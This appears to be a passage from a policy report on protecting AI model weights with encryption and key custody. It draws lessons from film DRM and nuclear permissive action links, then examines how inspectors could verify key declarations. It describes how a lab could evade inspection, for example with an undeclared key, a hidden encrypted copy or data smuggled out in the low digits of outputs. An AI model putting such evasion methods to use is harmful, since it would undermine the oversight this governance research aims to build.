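Revocation also depends on someone noticing the leak. The newest disc system, AACS 2.1, includes "traitor tracing", in which different groups of players decrypt slightly different versions of a film, so a pirated copy shows which group's keys leaked. Van Schaik and colleagues advise PowerDVD's maker to divide its users into small groups for this purpose. On recent discs, they found that one update to the revocation list had excluded 1,000 players, while several earlier updates combined had excluded only 45.

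Tracing works against pirates because they publish what they copy. An intelligence agency that stole a model would keep its copy secret, so the lab might never learn which key to revoke.

Film companies also rely on the law when the technology fails, though this would not deter a foreign government. The AACS licensing body demanded in 2007 that websites take down its leaked key, and Google had code containing a Widevine key removed from GitHub in 2020. After the HDCP leak, a spokesperson quoted in TechSpot's *Intel* pointed out that US law forbids devices that circumvent copy protection.

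### How far weights resemble films

The lab's biggest advantage is that it has far fewer devices to protect. If each device had a one-in-a-billion chance of having its secret extracted, a thief would have a 99.3 percent chance of getting at least one secret from 5 billion Widevine devices, but only a 0.002 percent chance from the 20,000 accelerators considered earlier. Those accelerators are also in guarded buildings, whereas a film pirate can work on a player at home for months and buy another if he breaks it.

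A film lock also has to let the customer watch the film, and playing it once outputs all of it, which is why Roudot and Sabt could ignore the keys. A model outputs only answers, not the weights that its lock protects. At 100 tokens a second, it would take about 80 years to output a terabyte of text, and a thief could at most use the answers to train an imitation.

Stolen weights are also harder to use than a pirated film, which any laptop can play. Running the one-terabyte model takes at least 13 H100s, which rules out most hobbyists, but a state or a large company already has the chips.

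The thief's likely resources, however, make model weights much harder to protect than films. Hobbyists broke CSS and AACS in their spare time, and university teams broke Widevine and the Ultra HD lock. No film lock is publicly known to have faced an attacker nearly as capable as the state-backed one that the SL5 draft standard assumes.

Film studios can also tolerate more copying than AI developers can. A studio earns much of a film's income soon after release, and most customers keep paying even when free copies exist, so a lock that delays copying by a few months may be worth its cost. With a dangerous AI model, a single copy could be enough to cause the damage.

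The relevance of the film record to weights therefore depends on who has the hardware. The record is too pessimistic for a lab that runs its own model in its own guarded data centre. It is a much better guide for a model leased to a customer, or for accelerators owned by a state that wants to break a treaty, because the customer or state can take as long as it likes and practise on spare chips. The history of disc encryption suggests that locks would delay them by months or a few years, after which the protection would be permanently lost. Also, no studio has ever used DRM to restrain itself. Studios keep an unencrypted master copy of every film, much as a lab could keep a plaintext copy of its weights.

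### Models on phones and embedded chips

The resemblance is closest for models that run on customers' own devices. *Tessera*, the design for small devices described earlier, gives three reasons why weights are harder to protect there than in the cloud: the owner can open the device, its operating system offers attackers more ways in, and the AI processor usually shares its memory with the main processor. The paper demonstrates the last problem with an attack that read out every weight of three small models on an Nvidia Jetson, a computer for robots and cameras. The attack required only administrator rights and did not rely on a security flaw.

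Tessera would put a decryption circuit between the shared memory and the AI processor. It would decrypt 64 bytes at a time, so plaintext would exist only briefly and only inside the chip. The design is projected to keep 98.4 percent of the maximum memory speed, but nobody has built it in silicon, and its threat model excludes attackers who open the chip or disturb its voltage. Tessera licenses each device separately but gives every chip the same model key, so an owner who extracted the key from one chip could decrypt everyone's copy.

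*CryptoTensors* describes a format in which the model file contains its own licence terms. The user's software checks some of these terms, and the key broker enforces others before releasing a key. The format needs no special hardware, so on an ordinary computer the decrypted weights end up in memory that the customer controls. Like Widevine L3, it can keep out people who have no licence but does little to stop a licensed user from making a copy.

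*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), a Samsung project, removes the most important numerical patterns from a model's weights before the model is put on a phone. An authorised phone restores them using keys in its trusted hardware, which slows the model by less than 1 percent. Without the keys, an image generator produces shapeless pictures, and the small language model GPT-2 repeats one word over and over.

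Because the remaining weights are readable, an attacker can try to retrain them. The image generator originally scored 0.267 on a measure of how well pictures match their captions, and 0.118 when locked. Retraining on 100,000 examples raised the score to 0.231, recovering about three quarters of the loss. Ahn and colleagues still call this far below the original, and an older method they tested lost its protection after only 1,000 examples. They do not cover physical attacks or leaked keys, which broke most of the film locks.

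## Use-control locks on nuclear weapons

Around 1960, the United States kept nuclear weapons at its allies' bases in Europe, where someone might use them without its permission. It addressed this risk with permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code from a higher authority. PALs are a useful precedent for locked model weights because they let one party hold a weapon while another decides whether anyone can use it.

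### Who held the warheads in Europe

American law prohibited foreign governments from possessing American nuclear weapons, but in December 1957 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles offered to station warheads in NATO countries "under U.S. custody". *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly secret account by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), describes an arrangement in which the allies operated the aircraft and missiles and American detachments kept the warheads. NATO's military headquarters took "custody" to mean that an ally would have to use force to get a weapon without authorisation, but did not specify how much force.

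Using a nuclear weapon in Europe without permission might not have been hard. In January 1960 NATO's supreme commander in Europe put strike forces on alert with complete nuclear weapons aboard allied planes and missiles. Some missiles needed two keys to launch, one held by an American and the other by an officer of the allied unit. Aircraft could have less protection. By one account, visiting inspectors found a foreign pilot in an armed plane with a single young American sentry beside it. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist, told the sentry to shoot the bomb instead.

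A congressional committee that toured the bases in 1960 seriously doubted that these arrangements were legal. The Defense Department had assured Congress in 1958 that it would keep nuclear components separate from aircraft and missiles. The committee recommended a PAL on every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

| Part of the system | Who controlled it, once PALs were fitted | Counterpart for a locked model |
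|---|---|---|
| Aircraft or missile | The ally | The data centre's accelerators |
| Warhead | American guards at the ally's base | The encrypted weights |
| Code | American commanders | The data key |
| Decision to use the weapon | The US president, or someone he had authorised | The key broker's release policy |

The comparison is weakest in the second row of the table, because American soldiers guarded the warheads, whereas a customer's own staff look after the disks that hold a leased model.

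### Kennedy's order

President Kennedy stopped supplying more weapons for allied forces until plans for PALs were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. He ordered the locks on 6 June 1962 in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). An attached memo by Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, lists four possible aims, in order of technical difficulty:

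1. Stop a deranged individual from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or a battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought existing measures already partly achieved the first aim. He thought fully achieving the fourth would require a mechanism that destroyed the weapon when someone tried to bypass the lock.

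At Wiesner's request, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the weapons, had estimated the cost of five programmes. The smallest, estimated at $2.9 million, covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the largest, which covered all weapons assigned to NATO, including those for American forces. The commission expected it to cost $23.4 million and be finished in August 1964.

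Bellovin (2025), a computer scientist who has studied the history of PALs, writes in *When your security is too secure* that senior officers took the order as a sign that Kennedy distrusted them. He says the real concerns were the host countries and that Warsaw Pact troops might overrun a base. Wiesner's third aim suggests that the White House was also worried about its own forces.

OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a reprint of the National Security Archive's notes, describes a 1961 memo in which John Pender, a State Department lawyer, pointed out that a lock could not prevent an ally from seizing a weapon but would probably remove the main motive for doing so. Encryption also gives a thief less reason to steal model weights, but the effect is weaker because a thief can copy an encrypted file at little risk and wait for the key to leak, whereas seizing an American warhead could start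 a war.

Wiesner noted that the codes could be kept at any level of command, even with the American officer guarding the weapon. Giving that officer the code would leave the weapon as ready for use as it had been without a lock. Knowing that a weapon has a permissive action link (PAL) therefore reveals little about who can use it, unless one also knows who has the code.

Installation was slow, although the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave it the highest priority. In 1974, during an armed dispute between two NATO members, the US defense secretary learned that many tactical nuclear weapons still had no PAL. Fitting the rest took about two more years.

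### Building the lock into the weapon

The earliest locks had three-digit combinations, and some only blocked access to the place where an arming component had to go. A thief who tried one combination every ten seconds would get through all 1,000 in under three hours, or might find a way around the lock.

To prevent the second kind of attack, a January 1961 design memo proposed putting a small coded receiver deep inside the weapon. The receiver would interrupt the arming circuits until it got the right signal through a cable. Anyone who wanted to bypass it would have to take apart and rebuild the weapon. Designers at Livermore Laboratory worked on making the weapon disable itself if someone interfered with the lock, which they considered more practical than making the lock indestructible. By 1964 they had shown that this could work.

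| Type of lock | Length of code | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | 3 digits, later 4 | Later versions let two people each hold half the code |
| Category A | 4 digits | An electromechanical switch for missiles |
| Category B | 4 digits | Control from an aircraft's cockpit; later models limited the number of attempts |
| Category C | 6 digits | Limited attempts as standard |
| Category D | 6 digits | Several codes, including ones for training and for disabling the weapon |
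| Category F | 12 digits | A longer code |

Peter Stein and Peter Feaver wrote in a 1987 study of these controls that entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass a Category D or F lock would permanently disable the weapon, which would then have to go back to the factory. They reported a belief that even someone with the drawings and the skills of a national weapons laboratory could not set off the weapon without the code. The designs are classified, so outsiders cannot test that belief.

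A limit on attempts makes a short code much safer. If a lock allows ten attempts at a six-digit code, for example, a thief has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing it. An encrypted file cannot count guesses or destroy itself, and a thief can test keys on as many copies as he likes, so the data key needs 256 bits instead of six digits.

Accelerators can count attempts and erase secrets, and flexHEG's sealed enclosure would protect its contents much as the later PALs do. Encryption has an advantage over a PAL, because a disabled warhead still contains nuclear material that a capable state could reuse, while ciphertext is worthless without its key. But no lock protects plaintext that gets out of the enclosure.

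### The dispute over the Minuteman codes

Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman missiles, which stood in silos in the United States. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed the decision on whether to fit them with PALs until a feasibility report was ready. Bellovin describes the coded switches later used on these missiles as a measure separate from PALs, intended to restrain the launch crews.

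Minuteman launch centres had a lock panel with eight code wheels. Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote that Strategic Air Command, which operated the missiles, had set the code to 00000000, and that crews following the launch checklist had to check that no other digit had been dialled by accident. He said the command worried far less about an unauthorised launch than about the lock delaying a wartime one. Robert McNamara, who was defense secretary when the missiles entered service, told Blair he was outraged, because he believed he had personally made sure that the missiles had working locks.

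The Air Force denied this, telling the House Armed Services Committee that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied with evidence from Air Force documents. According to a manual in force in 1973, the wheels would normally be set to 00000000, and its launch checklist has no step for entering a code. The crew enabled the missiles just by turning a switch, then turned their launch keys. A checklist from March 1978 adds a step for entering an unlock code.

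According to Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which Blair quotes, the change arose from a plan to save money by employing fewer crew members. The command planned to let one member of each crew sleep on duty to make up for the extra shifts. It removed the enabling code from the launch centres so that the other member could not launch alone. New panels would work only with a code that arrived with the launch order.

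These documents strongly support Blair's main point, that until 1977 crews could enable their missiles without receiving a code from higher command. It is less certain that the zeros were the code. The 1973 manual mentions a "secure code" that became available when someone turned the switch, so the panel may have stored the real code electronically, with zeros as the wheels' resting position. In that case the denial could be literally true but still misleading, because the crew already had everything needed to enable the missiles.

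Crews bypassed other safeguards for convenience. Blair says they had long slept on duty, violating the rule that two people must watch each other near nuclear controls. Bellovin had read that launch officers found a way for one person to turn two widely separated keys, using a spoon and a piece of string. In a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) concludes that the perceived need for readily usable weapons overrode concerns about safety, and that even presidents and defense secretaries were often unaware of the dangers.

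An AI lab would face a milder form of the same pressure, because its customers lose their service if its key broker fails. Its engineers might keep a spare copy of the data key for emergencies or set the broker to approve any machine. Before 1977, every Minuteman launch centre would have passed an inspection that checked only for a lock, so an inspector would also have had to check that the code was not already there.

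### Relying on people instead of codes

For decades the US Navy protected its submarines' missiles with procedures instead of coded locks. A launch required several keys and the participation of most of the crew. A submarine may be hard to reach by radio, so a lock that depended on a message could prevent an authorised launch. Locks were also less necessary because thieves are unlikely to get aboard a submarine. The Navy added a coded control system only in the late 1990s.

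The United States offered PAL technology to the Soviet Union in 1971, but the Soviet government was not interested. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, described the Soviet method as people watching people who watched other people. Accounts differ on when the Soviet Union added technical controls. Later, when the United States considered giving PALs to Pakistan, Pakistani officials feared the devices would contain a hidden kill switch. A state asked to put its AI models on a rival's chips could reasonably have the same fear.

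A missing code cannot make procedures fail, but procedures depend on the people who carry them out. Even weapons with PALs need reliable guards. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Europe* (Kristensen, 2005) reports that the Air Force had to improve its units at allied bases in 1994 because too many of their staff were inexperienced.

### Why a broken lock matters more for weights

Ukraine's experience shows that a state can possess nuclear weapons without being able to use them. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory, but Russia controlled the locks and the command system. Ukraine might have rebuilt some of the weapons with enough time, but in 1994 it agreed to their destruction. A country that hosted encrypted weights without their keys would be in a similar position. However, inspectors who watch a warhead being dismantled know that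 there is one fewer, whereas a country that deletes an encrypted model may have another copy.

Guards can also notice that a warhead is missing. The owner can then try to recapture or destroy it, so the lock may need to hold only for days or weeks. Someone who copies weights leaves the original in place, and can spend years trying to unlock the copy without anyone knowing.

The consequences of a single failure differ even more. The Pentagon's official history puts the American stockpile in the early 1960s at 25,914 weapons. A thief with a 1 in 10,000 chance of defeating each lock could expect to get two or three working weapons if he tried them all. That would be a catastrophe, but the other weapons would stay locked. Opening just one of the 20,000 accelerators considered earlier would release the model that all the others protect.

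A PAL gives little protection once a commander has released its code, just as a key broker cannot take back a data key it has released. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, points out that American nuclear controls focus on preventing unauthorised use before the president authorises any. It argues that no command system can combine the flexibility war requires with the tight control needed to prevent unauthorised launches.

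PALs were also much easier politically than a treaty on AI would be. The United States used them to control its own weapons, not to prove anything to a rival. American officials chose the codes and could release them whenever the president wished. The Soviet Union had no right to inspect the locks, and even locks that worked perfectly would not have limited what the president could order. Locks on AI weights would likewise not limit a lab that kept all the keys instead of sharing control of them with other states.

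## Can an inspector rule out hidden keys and copies?

An owner can deceive an inspector simply by keeping a copy made before the model was locked, without having to get past the lock as a thief would. In the running example, the lab declares that its trillion-parameter model now exists only as ciphertext, that one data key *D* decrypts it, and that a wrapping key *K* in an HSM protects *D*. The regulator sends an inspector to check these claims.

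### Why watching keys may only move the problem

A sceptic would say that the regime has replaced a file that is hard to find with a key that is much harder to find. The key is about 31 billion times smaller than the one-terabyte file. The lab can write it on paper, or convert it into 24 words that someone could memorise, chosen from a list of 2,048. The lab might not need to store the key at all. If an engineer calculates *D* from a long sentence that two executives remember, the executives can recreate it whenever they like, and a search will not find it. Copying a key also leaves no trace on the original.

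Key custody makes cheating easier to hide in one respect, because a lab can leave the encrypted weights in plain view and conceal only a 32-byte key.

Counting keys does not help either. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that it is usually much harder to show that something does not exist than that it does. Inspectors can partly get around this when they know the total supply. For example, the more of a country's computing power its declared work accounts for, the less is left for secret work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* builds its method on this kind of accounting, partly because stored data takes up much less space than chips. Both publications are about computing power, which is much easier to count than keys. AI chips come from a few factories, but anyone can make a 256-bit key by tossing a coin 256 times, so an inspector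 has no total to check the lab's list against.

### What keys offer that files do not

An inspector could learn little from searching for files. The size of the weights makes them hard to send over a network unnoticed, but a terabyte fits on a memory card no bigger than a fingernail, and an inspector would have little chance of finding that card in a large laboratory.

Keys can also provide evidence that files cannot. An inspector can't tell from a file where else it has been. A key generated inside an HSM, however, need never have existed anywhere else, and the HSM can sign a statement that it generated the key. Inspectors can count and seal HSMs, and the devices can log every use. The lab can then make a positive claim about a declared object, namely that this device created this key on this date. Harack and colleagues consider such claims far easier to check than claims about undeclared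 objects.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the lab has a hidden copy of the file, which could be in any of 10,000 places. If she searches 100 of them and finds nothing, her estimate falls only to 49.7 percent. Now suppose she also thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a hidden copy of the key, but she watches the lab create the key under conditions that would expose nine out of ten attempts to copy it. If she sees nothing wrong, her estimate falls to 9 percent. The search lowers her estimate less because there are always more places to look, whereas the lab creates the key only once.

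The inspector's confidence about the key extends to the weights only if she can answer three questions. Did the HSM create the declared key? Does a usable copy of that key exist? Does the lab also hold the weights in plaintext, or encrypted under another key?

### Did the HSM create the declared key?

An inspector who attends the key ceremony can get good evidence of where a key came from, because the HSM's signed statement and her observations support each other. For a key created before the inspection regime began, she has only the signed statement and the lab's records.

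In both cases she has to trust the device. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya separates equipment that inspectors should watch continuously from equipment they can check by sampling, and lists some that they should never trust. The last group includes any information-processing chip that the party relying on it did not make domestically, even if that party has inspected it. By this rule, a Chinese inspector could never rely on an American HSM, or an American inspector on a Chinese one.

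Harack and colleagues explain that inspection cannot rule out hidden keys and copies on advanced chips, because nobody knows how to image their billions of transistors without destroying them, or how to prove that two chips are identical. Much simpler chips, made with older manufacturing methods, can be imaged reliably. An HSM handles small secrets and doesn't need a cutting-edge processor, so two rival states could plausibly build one together from parts simple enough for both to check. Building an AI accelerator this way would be much harder.

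### Does a usable duplicate exist?

Ruling out hidden copies of the wrapping key means proving a negative, but a limited one. If *K* was generated inside an HSM, the HSM permits it to leave in only a few ways, and the inspector can check those against the key's attributes and the HSM's log.

An attack on the device is harder to exclude, because the HSM is in the lab's own building. A hardware security expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* said that researchers had broken the guarantees of an HSM whenever they had got hold of one. The paper uses "HSM" broadly, and its example is an Intel security module that a graduate student broke with a laptop in 2020, despite the module's high certification. The remark is only one expert's impression, but a lab with a government's help would have far more resources than a student.

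The data key *D* is more exposed than the wrapping key because the broker has sent it to thousands of accelerators. Harack and colleagues describe a partial check called a liveness ping. Every few seconds, the regulator sends each machine a challenge that the machine can answer only with its secret key, so a machine that its owner took apart would miss some pings. If the owner had already copied the secret key, another machine could answer instead, so Harack and colleagues suggest having inspectors present when the machines are installed. They also warn that AI chips often fail, so a machine that stops answering is not reliable evidence of tampering.

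A better defence is to make the lab's own duplicate useless. Harack and colleagues propose hardware that encrypts outgoing data under two keys, one from the party under inspection and one from the inspecting party. If *D*₁ is the lab's key and *D*₂ the regulator's, the stored model is

*C* = Enc(*D*₂, Enc(*D*₁, *W*)).

The lab could keep a hundred copies of *D*₁ and still be unable to read the weights. The regulator therefore no longer has to prove that the lab has no duplicate of *D*₁, and can concentrate on protecting *D*₂. This is a major improvement, because the regulator can vouch for a key it holds much more easily than for one the lab holds.

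Harack and colleagues intend the double lock to be temporary. Once the model passes its checks, the regulator hands over its key and the lab gets its plaintext. For permanent custody, the regulator would have to keep *D*₂ and release it only to attested accelerators. Both keys would then be inside chips the lab owns, where the lab could try to extract them.

Cankaya argues more optimistically that random checks can deter cheating without perfect security, because a state that wants to appear compliant must avoid being caught even once. If each secret computation had a 5 percent chance of exposure, a state that ran 100 of them would have a 99.4 percent chance of being caught. This is persuasive for computations on monitored chips, which a cheater would have to repeat, but much less so for keys, because the lab has to copy *D* only once and would face the 5 percent risk only once. Cankaya also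 points out that attackers can practise in secret on replicas of the equipment and use only the methods that work.

### Does the lab hold the weights in another form?

Suppose *K* and *D* are exactly as the lab declared, and no duplicate of either exists. If the lab ever had the weights in plaintext, it could have chosen an undeclared key *D*′ and made a second ciphertext:

*C*′ = Enc(*D*′, *W*).

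The company could then erase the plaintext and truthfully report that no plaintext copy exists and that nobody has copied *D*. The inspector could examine *C*′ without recognising it, because its fingerprint differs from that of *C* and, without *D*′, it looks like any other encrypted file, such as a payroll backup.

An inspector could ask the lab to decrypt every encrypted file it owns. A company with trade secrets would probably refuse, and the request might not work anyway. VeraCrypt, a free disk-encryption program, lets users hide a second encrypted volume inside the first, so the lab could give her a password that opens only the harmless files in the outer volume.

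A search for the model's fingerprint could also miss a readable copy. Changing a single weight gives the file a new fingerprint but leaves the model practically unchanged. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each also changes the fingerprint, though it reduces the model's quality somewhat. A useful declaration would therefore have to cover every form from which someone could recover the weights or a close equivalent.

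None of the evidence about *K* and *D* shows whether such copies exist, so the inspector must again look for files. Harack and colleagues say that credibly demonstrating that nobody has copied a piece of data is extremely difficult. Scher and Thiergart think guarding the weights at a few monitored sites is more promising than locking them to particular chips, provided the security can withstand the developer itself.

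If the weights were encrypted from the first training step, in hardware that both sides trust, the lab never had plaintext from which to make *C*′, and the inspector can concentrate on what crossed the hardware's boundary. Harack and colleagues describe gateways that would use both parties' keys to encrypt everything leaving a data centre. But some outputs, such as answers to customers, still have to be readable, and Harack and colleagues warn that an owner might hide data in the last digits of numbers, where it would look like noise.

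A key is easier to smuggle out than a model because it is much smaller. If the lab could hide one bit in each 32-bit number it sends out, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take 32 terabytes of output, which inspectors could probably notice or prevent. A 256-bit key would take only 256 numbers, or one kilobyte. The approved training program must therefore keep every decryption key away from any code that the lab can use to shape the program's outputs.

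Experts disagree about whether and when rival states could have hardware good enough for this. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could make a small number of data centres verifiable in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that some experts expect verification through AI hardware to reach production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. The board also doubts that today's confidential computing can keep secrets from every state.

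### An inspection visit

The published work on verifying AI agreements covers keys only briefly. Scher and Thiergart consider encrypting weights to particular chips, and Harack and colleagues consider joint encryption. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief covers audits, software, hardware and whistleblowers, but not the custody of keys. None of these sources sets out a full procedure for inspecting keys, though their methods can be combined into one.

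Suppose the inspector visits the lab six months after it encrypted its model, which it had trained on ordinary chips. Before she arrives, the lab declares its HSMs, every clone and backup of its keys, the people who can change the broker's policy, and 20,000 accelerators. It also submits a cryptographic fingerprint of every checkpoint it saved, as Cankaya suggests. The fingerprints don't reveal the weights, but they stop the lab from substituting a different checkpoint later.

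At the site, she watches staff create a new wrapping key, wrap *D* with it and delete the old one. She also checks the seals and the cameras at the doors. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to be needed intensively at first, and later only for random checks, specific suspicions and changes of equipment. The ceremony gives her good evidence about the new wrapping key but none about *D*, which the lab generated outside the HSM six months ago.

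She then picks 200 accelerators at random and compares their serial numbers and seals with the declaration. If the lab has opened one of the 20,000, her chance of picking it is 1 percent.

An inspector can check the logs in full. Suppose the HSM recorded 20,412 releases of *D*, but the accelerators' records account for only 20,409. Three servers may have crashed while loading the model, or an undeclared machine may have received the key. Cankaya warns that a cheater can blame such a mismatch on a malfunction, but that an inspector who treats every malfunction as cheating will soon destroy the agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests responding in steps, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation to a temporary shutdown of the cluster. That seems sensible, but a regulator can tolerate less ambiguity about keys than about a few hours of computing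 time on one chip, because a single unexplained release of *D* could unlock every copy of the model.

Finally, she might test what the declared accelerators are running. Harack and colleagues outline a speculative challenge that an accelerator could answer within about 50 milliseconds only if it already had the declared model in memory. Loading a model takes at least several seconds, so sending the challenge to every accelerator at once would expose any that were running something else. Nobody has yet designed a suitable challenge, and the test would not reach undeclared accelerators.

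A lab that planned to cheat would have made its preparations long before the visit:

| What the inspector checks | What the lab would have done beforehand |
|---|---|
| The list of keys | Made *D*′ on a laptop and left it off the list |
| Checkpoint fingerprints | Saved a second copy of the final checkpoint under *D*′ |
| The creation of a new wrapping key | Nothing, since the ceremony can be genuine |
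| A sample of accelerators | Bought two servers that were never registered |
| The HSM's and broker's logs | Nothing, since the hidden copy uses neither |
| Staff interviews | Limited the secret to two or three loyal people |

To hide a key or a copy, the lab would only have to claim falsely that its declaration was complete. It would not have to forge a log, break a seal or open a chip.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest part, because a rational cheater chooses the route with the lowest risk. For a model that once existed in plaintext, the easiest route is to keep a copy from that time. Better HSMs, stricter ceremonies and larger samples of accelerators would not prevent this. They would help more with a model trained inside trusted hardware, because a cheating lab would have to attack the equipment the inspector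 is checking.

### Accomplices and informants

An inspector's best chance of learning about a hidden copy may be a tip from someone who knows about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, and says they could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors from the company, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254.

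The paper also describes how a whistleblower programme could work in a country that watches its citizens closely. The lab would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building secured by the inspectors. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could identify an informant by how long they stayed. Employees could read the parts of the lab's declaration about their own work and report anything false. An inspector interested in keys would want to see the engineers who encrypted the weights, managed the backups and set up the HSMs.

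The difficulty is that hiding a key takes very few people. If each person who knew a secret had a 2 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is:

| People who know | Chance of disclosure within a year |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6% |
| 30 | 45% |
| 300 | 99.8% |

Secretly training a frontier model might take hundreds of people, and secretly running one for a government agency perhaps dozens. Keeping a spare copy might take three, whom the lab could choose for their loyalty and watch closely. The paper acknowledges that such a group could defeat whistleblower programmes and interviews. It also predicts that AI will reduce the number of people needed, though it suggests that AI systems doing the engineers' work could be trained to report violations.

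Intelligence agencies can look for hidden keys and copies without the lab's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. An intercepted message about a spare key could be more useful to a regulator than a year of matching logs, although the agency that intercepted it might not want to reveal how.

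All these methods are more likely to expose the use of a hidden copy than its existence. A card in a safe needs no electricity or staff, but running the model takes chips, as well as operators and people who receive the answers, who might talk or attract attention. Scher and Thiergart suggest that if a country deployed a powerful model widely, outsiders could often infer its existence from the economic effects. They consider cyber operations and AI development much harder to detect, and a rival state might fear those uses most.
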